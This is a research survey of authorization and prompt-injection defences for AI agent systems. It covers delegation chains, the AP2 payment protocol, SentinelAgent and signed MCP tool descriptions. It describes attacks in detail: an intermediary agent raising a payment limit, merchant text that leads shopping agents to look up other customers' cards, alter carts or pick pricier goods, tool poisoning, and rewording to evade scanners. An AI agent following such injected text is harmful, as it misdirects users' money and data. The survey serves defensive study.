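A deputy misuses permission it really has, but in a chain of agents, a participant may also be able to rewrite the permission itself. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested this in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* with a simulated medical reimbursement. A client's request passed from a Patient Agent to a Hospital Agent and then to an Insurance Agent, which made the final decision.

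The researchers added three layers of verification and tried 15 kinds of tampering. Fourteen failed.

| Layer | What it verifies | Attacks it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Caller context | Signed details about the agent making the current request | None, because the request signature caught changes to these details first |
| Authorisation evidence | A tag, made with a shared key, that covers the original permission, the chain of agents and the dates | Five kinds of change to the permission (amount, beneficiary, insurance cover, treatment and action), an unauthorised agent, a wrong destination, and reused or expired evidence |
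| Request signature | Each agent's own digital signature on the request it sends | A false sender, changes to the request text, caller details or evidence, and a repeated request |

Each layer checks something different. An agent can put a valid signature on a new request that contains old evidence, and only the evidence layer catches the reuse. The request signature is still needed, because a genuine permission doesn't prove who is presenting it.

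The fifteenth attack added a permission to approve reimbursements partway along the chain. The software accepted the addition because it checked the order of the agents and the final destination but never compared each agent's permissions with the next agent's. Donno and colleagues tested this part of the software separately, so the result shows that a rule was missing but does not demonstrate a complete attack by an outsider.

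In a further experiment, the attacker was the Hospital Agent, which legitimately held its own signing key and the key for the authorisation evidence. The original permission allowed a payment of up to €120. The Hospital Agent raised this limit to €9,000, calculated a new tag and signed a new request to the Insurance Agent. The request passed every layer and the insurer's own checks.

Every cryptographic check returned the correct result. The request came from the Hospital Agent, and a holder of the shared key had made the tag. The mistake was to treat that tag as proof that the permission had not changed since the start of the chain. The design gave the key to every component that had to check the evidence, so each of them could also rewrite that evidence.

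Donno and colleagues suggest preserving the originator's digital signature along the chain. The Hospital Agent could then check the €120 limit but couldn't sign a new one in the originator's name. They also suggest access tokens whose permissions an intermediary can only narrow, such as macaroons, introduced in 2014. Both approaches add work, such as managing more keys or policies.

This experiment modelled a dishonest participant, not an agent that had read an injected instruction. An injection could have the same effect if the agent could change the amount before its software calculated the tag. Keeping the keys away from the language model wouldn't prevent this if the software signed whatever amount the model supplied.

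### Valid proof, wrong intent

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that correct cryptography doesn't imply correct meaning. It considers an agent that an injection has hijacked while the agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can prove which code is running. The hardware correctly confirms that nobody has altered the agent's code. The agent can also prove that it has permission to read a database, and then steal the data. Its credentials stay valid because the injection changed the agent's goal but not its identity.

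They call this the semantic intent gap, and doubt whether cryptography can ever close it. The argument is strong against credentials that only identify an agent or grant it broad access. It is weaker when a user has approved one exact action, as in Dongol's proofs, because the software can then compare the action with the approval without working out what the agent intends. This check works only if the attacker didn't influence the approval, as Dongol assumes.

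Software can limit the damage from hostile content without detecting bad intent. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, all three restrict which tools an agent can use, but none checks whether the values in each call are authorised. An agent with permission to change a payout account could therefore choose any account.

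Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, compares those values with lists that an operator wrote in advance. In a small adaptive test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal over 40 rounds. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. The attacker might have found a gap with a larger budget, since an earlier fixed test had exposed a bug in how the prototype checked amounts. Mellafe Zuvic calls the result containment rather than a cure, because the model still follows the injected instructions.

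*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) provides better evidence of the benefit because it tests the same agents with and without the check. The system issues a short-lived signed token for each approved call. It also tracks where sensitive values came from and rejects, for example, a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. The table gives each result without the system and then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility lost without attacks |
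|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% | 2.0 points |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent and AGENTCAP stopped about the same number of attacks, but the agent completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack with Progent, compared with 74.9% with AGENTCAP. Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's policies by hand for each set of tasks, while a model generated Progent's, so the comparison partly reflects who wrote the policies. They ran each test once and didn't test an adaptive attacker.

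Narrow permissions didn't stop every attack on GPT-4o. Some of the successful attacks aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which involves no tool call to block. In others, the policy didn't protect the value that the attacker changed, or hadn't marked that value's source as untrusted. The model also supplies the stated purpose in each token, so a hijacked agent can give any purpose on the approved list.

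Tracking sources wouldn't automatically have stopped Leong's deputy. If the policy had treated every record with a valid tag as trusted, the attacker's choice of file would have counted as trusted too. The token's scope still limited the loss to temporary files, whereas a token for the whole workspace would have put the user's project at risk.

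## Signed payments: the AP2 protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to let agents shop and pay on people's behalf. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes signed records called mandates, which limit what an agent may buy, much as Leong's tokens limited what an agent could delete. But a shopping agent has to read product descriptions written by merchants, so a dishonest merchant can put text in front of the agent without breaking into any system. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured how far such text could change a purchase that AP2 still accepted as valid.

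### One purchase and its three mandates

The first version of AP2 has an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. The original AP2 specification includes a sample order for one pair of Nike shoes at $120. With the user present, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The shopping agent writes an intent mandate describing what the user wants, and the user confirms it.
2. The merchant's agent puts together a cart. The merchant signs this cart mandate, which commits it to supplying the shoes for $120.
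3. The user chooses a card. The user's wallet, which AP2 calls the credentials provider, gives the shopping agent a token that stands for the card.
4. The agent writes a payment mandate for $120 that refers to this order.
5. A trusted screen shows the user the cart and the payment. The user approves them, and the user's device signs the approval.
6. The merchant's payment processor uses the payment mandate to get the card details from the wallet, then charges the card.

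A user who won't be there at the time of purchase signs the intent mandate instead, such as an instruction to buy the shoes when the price drops below $100.

Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines only two types of mandate, checkout and payment, but each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, while a closed one covers a particular cart. Louck and colleagues tested version 0.2 but kept the older names, which correspond roughly to the new ones as follows.

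| First version | Version 0.2 | What it authorises |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Open checkout and open payment mandates | Any purchase within the approved limits |
| Cart mandate | Closed checkout mandate | One particular cart |
| Payment mandate | Closed payment mandate | One payment for that cart |

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of version 0.2, explain how the closed mandates fit together. Both contain the same digest of the checkout that the merchant signed:

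checkout_hash = transaction_id = hash(merchant-signed checkout)

If someone steals the payment mandate and attaches it to a different cart, the digests no longer match and the payment fails. When the user is absent, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key, which the open mandates specify. The merchant and the wallet check that the purchase stays within the user's limits.

### Limits in place of prevention

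AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore tries to limit what a misled agent can do. If an injection leads the agent to choose a malicious product, the merchant's signature still guarantees the offer's integrity, and the limits in the open mandates are supposed to keep the worst-case damage "strictly bounded".

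Prakash and others make the same argument for delegation tokens, and it has the same weakness, because somebody has to set the limits. Version 0.2 comes with two sample shopping agents that developers can build on. According to Louck and colleagues, the agent for absent users sets a list of allowed payees and a range of amounts. The agent for users who are present creates both mandates with no constraints, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list of constraints is empty.

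The empty list is consistent with the specification, under which a user who is present approves the exact cart instead of setting limits in advance. But the protection then depends on the user noticing a problem on the approval screen. A user may well notice an extra item, but could only notice that the agent has picked a needlessly expensive product if they knew about the cheaper one. Many of the testers in Anthropic's study of coding approvals missed much more obvious dangers.

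A mistaken approval can also count against the user in a dispute. The original AP2 specification describes a case in which the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart. The main evidence would be the cart mandate, which lists the blue shoes and carries the user's signature. AP2 leaves the payment networks to decide who is liable, but this evidence would presumably favour the merchant.

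Users who leave the agent to shop alone are better protected in one respect. They sign the limits before the agent contacts any merchant, so a product description can't influence those limits. But the agent still drafts them, and Aviv and colleagues don't assume they match what the user meant.

An amount limit also applies to each purchase separately, so a hijacked agent might try to make several purchases with one open mandate. AP2 makes the language-model part of the agent responsible for not signing overlapping purchases, although that is the part that an injection can mislead. The protocol allows the payment companies to reject such purchases but doesn't require them to.

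### Three ways to corrupt a purchase

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already noted that AP2 gives strong guarantees about what the agent executes but doesn't constrain how it decides, which is the gap Louck and colleagues investigated. According to them, the earlier study ran only ten trials of a single shoe purchase and tested no defence.

The attacker in the newer study is a merchant that the marketplace has admitted. It controls its product descriptions, the order of its products and the carts it signs, but not the user's request, the agent's instructions or the wallet. Louck and colleagues ran AP2's version 0.2 software unmodified, using the sample agent for users who are present. Their main results come from Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models, because the sample agents use that line by default.

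| Attack | What it corrupts | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The lookup of payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Branded Whisper | The contents of the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Selection Whisper | The choice between displayed products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

In Vault Whisper, the merchant's text leads the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. The sample wallet identifies customers by email address, and the agent chooses which address to send. The wallet returns a label for the other customer's card, such as its brand and last four digits, and the label enters the agent's context. The attacker doesn't get the full card number or make a payment with the card.

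The agent is a confused deputy here, because the merchant can't query the wallet but can get the agent to do it. The lookup happens before there is a cart to sign, so no mandate could have prevented it. The wallet could have prevented it with an ordinary access check, by returning only the logged-in user's cards. Louck and colleagues acknowledge this. The 90% rate therefore reflects a flaw in the sample wallet as well as the model's tendency to follow the merchant's instructions.

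The Branded Whisper attack changes the cart through the merchant's text, which may add a product, raise a price, redirect the payment, or promote one product over another. An attack counted as successful if the signed cart contained an item the merchant hadn't displayed, a changed price, or a total that didn't equal the sum of its line items. The signatures on such a cart are valid because AP2 checks the mandates against each other but not against the original listing.

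In Selection Whisper, the merchant adds one factual claim about a product's availability or its relation to another product, without any instruction, and the agent recommends the more expensive product. The cart then accurately describes a product that the merchant displayed, at the displayed price. The attack resembles the misleading true statements that changed agents' answers about medicine and code, except that the merchant's claim can be false, and the agent often has no other source to check it against.

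The rates for the first two attacks come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording against an undefended agent. In the first round, Vault Whisper succeeded 32% of the time and Branded Whisper 14%, so the published rates apply to an attacker who has already tested and revised the wording. The third rate, for Selection Whisper, isn't directly comparable because it comes from a newer model. On the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time.

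All three rates measure what the agent did, not completed sales. No real shoppers took part, so the study doesn't show how many people would have noticed the problem before approving the cart.

### Seventeen Google models and two others

Louck and colleagues tested Selection Whisper on seventeen Google models, from small open-weight ones to the Pro versions. It succeeded on every one, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. They also tested one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows some of the results.

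| Model | Selection Whisper success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 63.4–81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 67.1% | 56.1–76.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 56.7–76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 51.2–71.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48.1% | 37.4–58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 31.5–51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% | 15.8–33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | 0.2–6.5% |

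Paying for a stronger Google model didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first appeared to resist every attack because a limit on output length cut off its replies before it named a product. In Leong's deletion trials, the same kind of limit had made Claude look more cautious than it was. The tests stop at Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they don't show how Gemini 4 would do.

A model that resists injected instructions can still accept a merchant's claims. In a separate test of Vault Whisper on eight models, Gemma 4 31B looked up the victim's card in one of 20 attempts, but it accepted the merchant's claim about two-thirds of the time. Developers train models to ignore commands in outside text, but Selection Whisper doesn't contain a command.

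Claude Opus 5 treated the merchant's claim as something to verify. It either declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, asked the merchant about availability, or suggested a third product. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on the merchant's claim in nine of 32 scenarios in a related test. Opus 5 did so in none, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in one.

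Louck and colleagues conclude that AP2's owner can't rely on the model, because the owner doesn't choose which models its partners use. That is a good reason to put checks in the protocol. But a company that runs its own shopping agent can choose its model, and switching from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Opus 5 would have prevented about 98% of this attack's successes.

The effect also occurs outside AP2. In two unrelated agent frameworks, agents shown the claim chose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials. Without the claim, they never chose it, so a general preference for expensive products doesn't explain the result.

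It also worked on Google's consumer assistant, which has safeguards that the models lack on their own. The assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it fetched the same claim from a web page. Three other versions of the claim succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials. When the page contained no claim, the assistant never recommended the more expensive product. On the premium version of the assistant, the strongest claim succeeded in 11 of 13 trials. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the safeguard covers text the user types and not pages the assistant fetches, where a merchant's text would appear.

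### Binding the decision as well as the transaction

AP2's signatures bind the transaction, so nobody can change the cart, price or payee after signing. Louck and colleagues propose a defence, AP2 Verified-Intent Protection (A-VIP), that also binds some of the decisions leading up to the transaction. Its main checks compare records rather than judge whether the merchant's text is malicious.

For the payment lookup, A-VIP takes away the agent's ability to choose a customer. The agent sends only the ID of the current session, and the wallet works out whose session it is from the login. The wallet returns a signed token instead of card details:

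token = Sign(wallet's key, [session, cart digest, merchant, nonce, expiry time])

The token works once, for that cart, and only when the named merchant presents it. The researchers used a program called a model checker to go through every state of a small simulated system with three users and three merchants, one of them hostile. The victim's card never leaked. This is evidence about the design, but a real wallet's code could still contain mistakes.

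For the cart, A-VIP saves a copy of the listing when the merchant displays it. It accepts the signed cart only if:

- every line matches a displayed product and its price
- the quantity is no more than the user requested
- the currency matches the listing
- the total equals the sum of the lines
- the payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product

Tax, delivery and discounts can appear as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user's intent allows them. The check depends on an accurate copy of the listing. Louck and colleagues assume an honest shopping agent saves this copy, while AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software would therefore have to save the copy, because a misled model could alter both it and the cart.

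In Selection Whisper, the cart matches the listing, so neither check applies and price is the only warning sign left. If the user hasn't set a budget, A-VIP compares the chosen product with the cheapest one that meets the request and asks the user to confirm any extra spending.

| Attack | A-VIP's check | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Ties the lookup to the session | Blocks all, by design | No false positives, by design |
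| Branded Whisper | Compares the cart with the listing | Rejects all 7 kinds of altered cart | No false positives in 68 carts |
| Selection Whisper | Compares the cart with the listing | Blocks 0 of 68 | – |
| Selection Whisper | Asks about extra spending | Asks in 68 of 68 | Asks in 16 of 16 premium purchases without a budget, 0 of 8 with one |

The same 68 carts, all from successful Selection Whisper attacks, account for two of these results. Accepting them was a failure to stop the attack, but it was correct for a check that only looks for altered carts, because they matched their listings. The only other support for the claim of no false positives is the logic of the comparison. With 68 carts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.3%, and shops with changing prices or complicated discounts might cause errors that this sample didn't include.

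The perfect score for asking about extra spending also follows from the design, because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. A merchant would not trigger the question by promoting a product at the same price as its rival, or by selling an unwanted accessory as part of a single product. When A-VIP asks, it prevents the extra spending only if the user reads the question and refuses.

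A-VIP questioned every expensive purchase unless the user had set a budget, which is a burden for people who want an expensive product. Louck and colleagues argue that setting a budget removes these questions without weakening the protection, but this is doubtful when the budget is generous. If a budget of $200 counts as permission to spend up to $200, a merchant can move the agent from a $100 product to a $180 one without triggering a question. Elsewhere, they describe asking the user to confirm purchases within a generous budget, which would restore the protection but also bring back the questions.

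A-VIP includes a text scanner as a secondary layer, and the scanner's results support the decision not to rely on it. It flagged none of 1,000 ordinary product texts but 6 of 50 deliberately difficult ones. When language models rewrote the attacks with access to the scanner's verdicts, 79% of the Branded Whisper texts and 17% of the Vault Whisper texts got past it. Rewording an attack doesn't affect the comparison between the cart and the listing.

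### What AP2's own limits would have stopped

AP2 already provides some of this protection for developers who use it. Louck and colleagues checked corrupted purchases from 27 models against the two constraints set by the sample agent for absent users. The merchant's text had corrupted these purchases by making false claims about the transaction instead of giving instructions.

| What the attack changed | Purchases | Result with AP2's constraints |
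|---|---|---|
| Who receives the payment | 634 | The list of allowed payees rejects all |
| The price | 534 | An amount limit at the requested price rejects all |
| The product, for a dearer one | 567 | A tight amount limit rejects all |
| An added item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The amount limit accepts all |

If both constraints had been set, with a tight limit, AP2 would have rejected about three-quarters of these purchases. So for current users, much of the problem in the sample comes from empty constraints, which developers can fix without a new defence. A-VIP's comparison with the listing would catch the added items.

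This check compared recorded purchases against rules, without a live agent. The attacks weren't adapted to the constraints, and a merchant who guessed the limit could stay just below it. Setting a tight limit also requires the user to know roughly what the product should cost.

### Version 0.2 and Google's response

Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on 28 April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents purchases made while the user is absent as the version's main addition. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related system that Mastercard contributed, to develop standards for agent payments. In August, AP2's documentation still listed version 0.2 as current.

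The new version also added defences against reusing old mandates, an attack that other researchers had shown was possible in the first version. It didn't stop the merchant-text attacks, since Louck and colleagues ran them on version 0.2.

Aviv and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. One of the eight is text that misleads the agent before anyone signs. Its score combines a standard severity rating of 8.3 with a rating of 6.5 for features specific to agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability:

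(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

The factor of 0.97 reflects that the attacks have been demonstrated but nobody has observed them in real deployments. The high-risk band starts at 7.0, so this threat only just reaches it. The ratings are judgements about severity, not measured success rates. Aviv and colleagues built a test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available, and they demonstrated attacks covering all eight threats.

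Louck and colleagues reported Vault Whisper to Google. By their account, Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the fix depended on another unresolved issue. When they published in September 2026, the 90-day disclosure period had ended and the attack still worked on the current sample software. They had reported Selection Whisper separately, and Google was still reviewing it.

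## Signatures and an intent check combined: SentinelAgent

AP2's signatures fix the terms of a purchase but don't test whether the agent chose well. SentinelAgent, released in April 2026 and designed for US government agencies whose AI agents pass work to one another, is meant to check both permission and purpose. Each agent receives a signed delegation token, and a small language model tests whether each new subtask still fits the user's request.

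### Seven properties of a delegation chain

A central program called the Delegation Authority Service issues the tokens and runs the checks. It signs each token with a message authentication code, as Leong's software did for memory records. Because the service does the checking, the agents don't need the secret key. A dishonest agent therefore can't use the key to rewrite its own permission, as happened in Donno and colleagues' test.

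The design aims to guarantee seven properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authority narrowing | Each token's scope fits inside its parent's |
| Intent preservation | Each subtask still serves the user's original goal |
| Policy preservation | The agency's security rules apply at every step |
| Forensic reconstructibility | An investigator can trace any action back to the person who authorised it |
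| Cascade containment | Cancelling a token also cancels every token that came from it |
| Scope-action conformance | An agent makes only the calls its token permits |
| Output schema conformance | An agent returns only the types of output its token permits |

Six of these are deterministic, meaning software can check them exactly by comparing lists, signatures and dates. Intent preservation is probabilistic, because a model must estimate from the wording whether a subtask serves the goal.

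The developer argues that no exact test of intent is practical and wrote eight requests to illustrate the problem. One asks an agent to compare applicants' data with outside databases, which could be fraud detection or unauthorised surveillance. The request is worded the same either way, so a check of the wording alone can't distinguish them. SentinelAgent's language model flagged none of the eight requests at first, and only two after further training.

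### Checks before, during and after an action

Before an agent hands over a subtask, it must send the service a request naming the receiving agent, the permissions that agent will need and the subtask. The service checks that it recognises the receiving agent, that the permissions are no broader than the sender's, that the agency's rules allow the handover and that the sender's token hasn't expired.

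The service then checks intent in three stages. First, a keyword filter rejects subtasks that contain words associated with wrongdoing. Next, a natural language inference model decides whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The first statement says that the agent may pursue the user's goal and does only tasks that support it, and the second says that the agent is now doing this subtask. Framing the comparison this way reduced false positives from 18.0% to 2.0%. Finally, because the model tends to treat any change of topic as a contradiction, the service ignores a contradiction if the subtask contains ordinary office words and none from the keyword list.

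The inference model doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't order it to approve a subtask. But the subtask's wording can still mislead it, and that wording comes from an agent that may already have followed an injected instruction. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input to Claude Code's classifier for much the same reason.

If the subtask passes, the receiving agent gets a token with a manifest, which lists the calls the agent may make. A proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) checks every call against the manifest and blocks any that aren't listed. After each call, another check compares the output's type with a list of permitted types.

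The developer's example is an application for disability benefits. An intake agent is allowed to read records and check eligibility, and it gives a records agent permission only to read records. When the records agent tries to send data outside the agency, the proxy blocks the call. The records agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile of the applicants. The output check blocks the profile because the token permits only record data, summaries and counts.

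The output check works in this example because the harm would come from using the profile. The check would come too late to stop a payment or a deletion, so SentinelAgent has to rely there on the checks before and during the call.

All this takes about 20 milliseconds per step, including about 15 for the inference model. The call and output checks each take less than one millisecond.

### What each check caught

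The developer tested SentinelAgent on DelegationBench v4, a set of 516 scenarios from 13 areas of government work, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate. The full system caught all the attacks and blocked none of the legitimate scenarios.

| Checks in place | Attacks caught | Legitimate scenarios blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Intent check alone, original model | 20 of 150 | 0 of 366 |
| Call check alone | 130 of 150 | 0 of 366 |
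| Output check alone | 20 of 150 | 0 of 366 |
| Call and output checks | 150 of 150 | 0 of 366 |
| All three | 150 of 150 | 0 of 366 |

The intent check therefore caught nothing that the other two would have missed, but it caught 20 attacks earlier, before the agent received a token. The developer describes this as more efficient, since the service has less to do later and a hijacked agent has less time to act.

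The manifest was the main defence and caught every attack that involved a forbidden call. As in Rajagopalan and Rao's tests, the rules stopped the attacks, while the signature prevented agents from changing those rules.

Fine-tuning the inference model, which means training it further on examples from one field, raised its detection of malicious subtasks from 1.7% to 88.3%. The developer used 190 examples of government delegations, repeatedly training on most of them and testing on the rest. These rates are consistent with a rise from 1 to 53 out of 60 malicious examples, which is a small sample.

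The fine-tuned model also raised more false alarms, flagging 12.3% of the harmless examples. According to the developer, the rule about ordinary office words brings the system's false positive rate back to zero. But the rule could also cancel correct alarms, so the 88.3% and the zero may not both hold for the same configuration.

The developer also reports an 88.3% detection rate for the fine-tuned check on the benchmark. No whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage, so the figure probably comes from the 190 examples. The original model's benchmark result, 13.3%, is a more reliable measure of what the intent check contributed there.

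The intent check did worse against careful rephrasing. On its own, it caught only 13% of malicious subtasks that the developer had reworded to sound legitimate. The call and output checks caught those attacks because each attack still needed a call or an output outside the lists. The 88.3% measures detection of examples like those in the training set, not of text written to get past the model, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning solves this problem.

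### Attacks that stay within the lists

The same person designed SentinelAgent and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that at least one of the three checks could catch it. For example, 20 attacks used a forbidden call with a harmless description, and another 20 used a permitted call with a forbidden type of output. No category combined a permitted call, a permitted output and a harmless description. The developer acknowledges that such an attack would succeed and that the perfect score is specific to this benchmark.

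The invoice from the first section would be an attack of this kind. Suppose a payment agent's manifest includes the bank's payment call, and the note in the invoice leads the agent to pay Alice instead of Contoso. The user wanted an invoice paid, the payment call is on the manifest, and a payment confirmation is a normal type of output. The manifests in the developer's examples list calls but not the values passed to them, so none of these checks would distinguish a payment to Alice from one to Contoso. A token that named Contoso as the only payee, as in Prakash's design, would stop the payment.

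Only the intent check can catch an attack that stays within the lists. If the 13% rate applied to such attacks, about 87 in 100 would get through. The rate could be even lower for the invoice example, where the description of the subtask is accurate as well as harmless in tone.

The developer's own comparison with a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, points to the same gap. The developer claims that SentinelAgent fully covers nine of the risks but only partially covers the hijacking of an agent's goal, which is what an injected instruction does.

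In a separate test, the attacker knew the names of the permissions and the ID of a valid token, but not the permitted calls, the permitted outputs or the filter's keywords. The service blocked all 30 attacks and none of 10 legitimate requests. An attacker who has to guess what is on a list will usually guess wrong, so this result is weak evidence of how the service would handle an attacker who knows the lists. Some of their contents may also be easy to work out. For example, anyone who sends an invoice to an automated accounts department can assume that its agent is allowed to make payments.

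Another 45 attacks targeted the software itself with oddly written addresses, disguised output labels and similar tricks. All of them failed, which is useful evidence about the code. The developer calls this independent red-teaming, but also says a benchmark built by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

In two smaller tests, a language model wrote the delegation requests, so these tests come closer to real use than hand-written scenarios. SentinelAgent caught all 5 attacks among 28 steps in one test and all 10 attacks among 20 scenarios in the other, with no false positives. Neither these tests nor the benchmark measured how often an injection would have misled the agents without SentinelAgent. The benchmark's "no defence" result shows only that a system with no checks detects nothing.

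The developer also argues formally that the damage stays limited. In a simplified model where each agent has 11 possible actions, an attacker who gets past any one of the seven properties can take at most one of those actions. The developer checked all 126 combinations in which the attacker defeats some but not all of the properties, and in each case at least one property still constrained the attacker. But as with Dantuluri and Sundi's count of reachable actions, the number of actions left is a poor guide to the harm they can do. For example, an attacker can pay Alice through a permitted call without defeating authority narrowing or the manifest.

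A model checker also explored 2.7 million states of a simplified description of the system and found no violation of the six deterministic properties. It couldn't cover the intent check, and it didn't test the running code.

All of these results depend on the Delegation Authority Service being honest and available. To reduce this dependence, the developer simulated three copies of the service and required any two to sign each token. The system kept working when one copy crashed or produced bad signatures, and issued no tokens when two failed.

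### Signed tool descriptions and a model that vets them

In SentinelAgent, the manifest is a precise standard for checking a call, but no such standard exists for a tool's description, the plain-language text an agent reads to learn what the tool does. Under the Model Context Protocol, this text goes straight into the model's context, so an attacker who supplies a tool can put instructions in the description.

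Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, combined three defences against attacks of this kind. They published the study in December 2025 and later revised it with newer models. It covers three attacks:

- Tool poisoning hides an instruction in a tool's description.
- Shadowing uses one tool's description to change how the agent uses another, trusted tool. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool for this to work.
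- A rug pull changes a tool's description after someone has approved it.

In SentinelAgent, the tool's provider signs the tool's description, and the agent's software rejects any description that has changed since. This works well against rug pulls, but it can't detect an instruction that was already there when the provider signed. A second language model therefore checks each description for hidden instructions before the agent sees it. A set of simple rules also blocks suspicious behaviour while the agent is running.

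The revised study reports how often agents made unsafe calls with each layer alone and with all three together. The last column gives the share of unsafe calls each arrangement prevented.

| Defence | Unsafe calls | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | – |
| Signing only | 29% | 19% |
| Model vetting only | 22% | 39% |
| Simple rules only | 27% | 25% |
| All three | 15% | 58% |

The model was the most effective single layer, whereas SentinelAgent's intent check caught nothing that the other checks had missed. The difference comes from what the exact checks could test. A manifest check can block a forbidden call however the attacker describes it, but verifying a signature doesn't detect a hostile sentence that was already in the text when it was signed.

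Each layer also seems to have stopped some attacks that the others missed. If the three worked independently, the rate of unsafe calls with all of them in place would be:

36% × (29 ÷ 36) × (22 ÷ 36) × (27 ÷ 36) ≈ 13%

The measured rate was 15%, so the layers overlapped only a little. This test is better evidence for combining checks than SentinelAgent's perfect score, because it includes an undefended baseline and shows a gain from adding layers. However, the gain from signing depends on the mix of attacks. Signing would look better in a test with more rug pulls and useless in one with only poisoned descriptions.

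The combined defence still let through about four in ten of the unsafe calls that agents made without it. Jamshidi and colleagues leave attacks adapted to the defences to future work. The first version of the study included a limited test of optimised attacks on the models. An automated attacker with up to 50 tries per task reduced the share of poisoned calls that GPT-4 blocked from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the shares for DeepSeek and Llama fell similarly. That test compared models rather than layers of defence, so it doesn't show which layer would weaken most.

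The first version also reports false positives inconsistently. It states that the models blocked between 3% and 10% of calls to harmless tools, but a later table gives false positive rates of 91% to 97%. The formula behind that table subtracts the share of harmless calls blocked from 1, so the table shows the share allowed. The lower figures are therefore the false positive rates, and the study's remark that nearly all harmless calls were blocked is a mistake.

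Jamshidi and colleagues recommend first running the vetting model in "shadow mode", where it records its decisions without enforcing them, so that a developer can measure false alarms on real tools before the model blocks any. The researchers wrote the test descriptions themselves and gave the agents few other restrictions, so rates in a real deployment may differ from those they measured.

Signing can cover each request to use a tool as well as the tool's description. A system of this kind, described in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026), rejected over 98.7% of expired, malformed, reused or forbidden requests without using a model to vet them.

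### Signed messages and a model that assigns blame

SentinelAgent and the vetting model both try to stop an attack before it does harm. A language model can also use signed records after an attack to find out which agent was responsible. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents that belong to different organisations and have no central controller. Each agent does part of a task, decides what remains and chooses which agent should do it. No agent sees the whole task, so a malicious one is hard to identify.

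Every message in this system lists the work the agent has done, the work remaining, the deadline and the agents the user has allowed. It also includes a digest of the previous message, and the sender signs the whole message. This links the messages much as AIP links the blocks of a token. Each agent passes on the whole chain, and the next agent can check either the latest signature or all of them.

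After the task, an auditor repeats the cryptographic checks on the complete record. It then gives a language model a summary of each step, the number of steps and the time taken. The model labels one agent as malicious.

Laws and colleagues tested 13 types of attack in which a single malicious agent tried to produce wrong answers, waste time and money, or extract private information.

| How the system detected the attack | Types of attack | Malicious agent among those blamed | Precision |
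|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks during the task | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Language model after the task | 9 | 97% on average | 97% |
| All | 13 | 98% | 83% |

The signature checks have lower precision because a failed check implicates two agents. If an agent reports that a message arrived with a bad signature, the auditor can't tell whether the sender broke the rules or the receiver is lying, so it blames both. Laws and colleagues suggest keeping a record of such cases, since an agent that repeatedly appears in them is probably the culprit.

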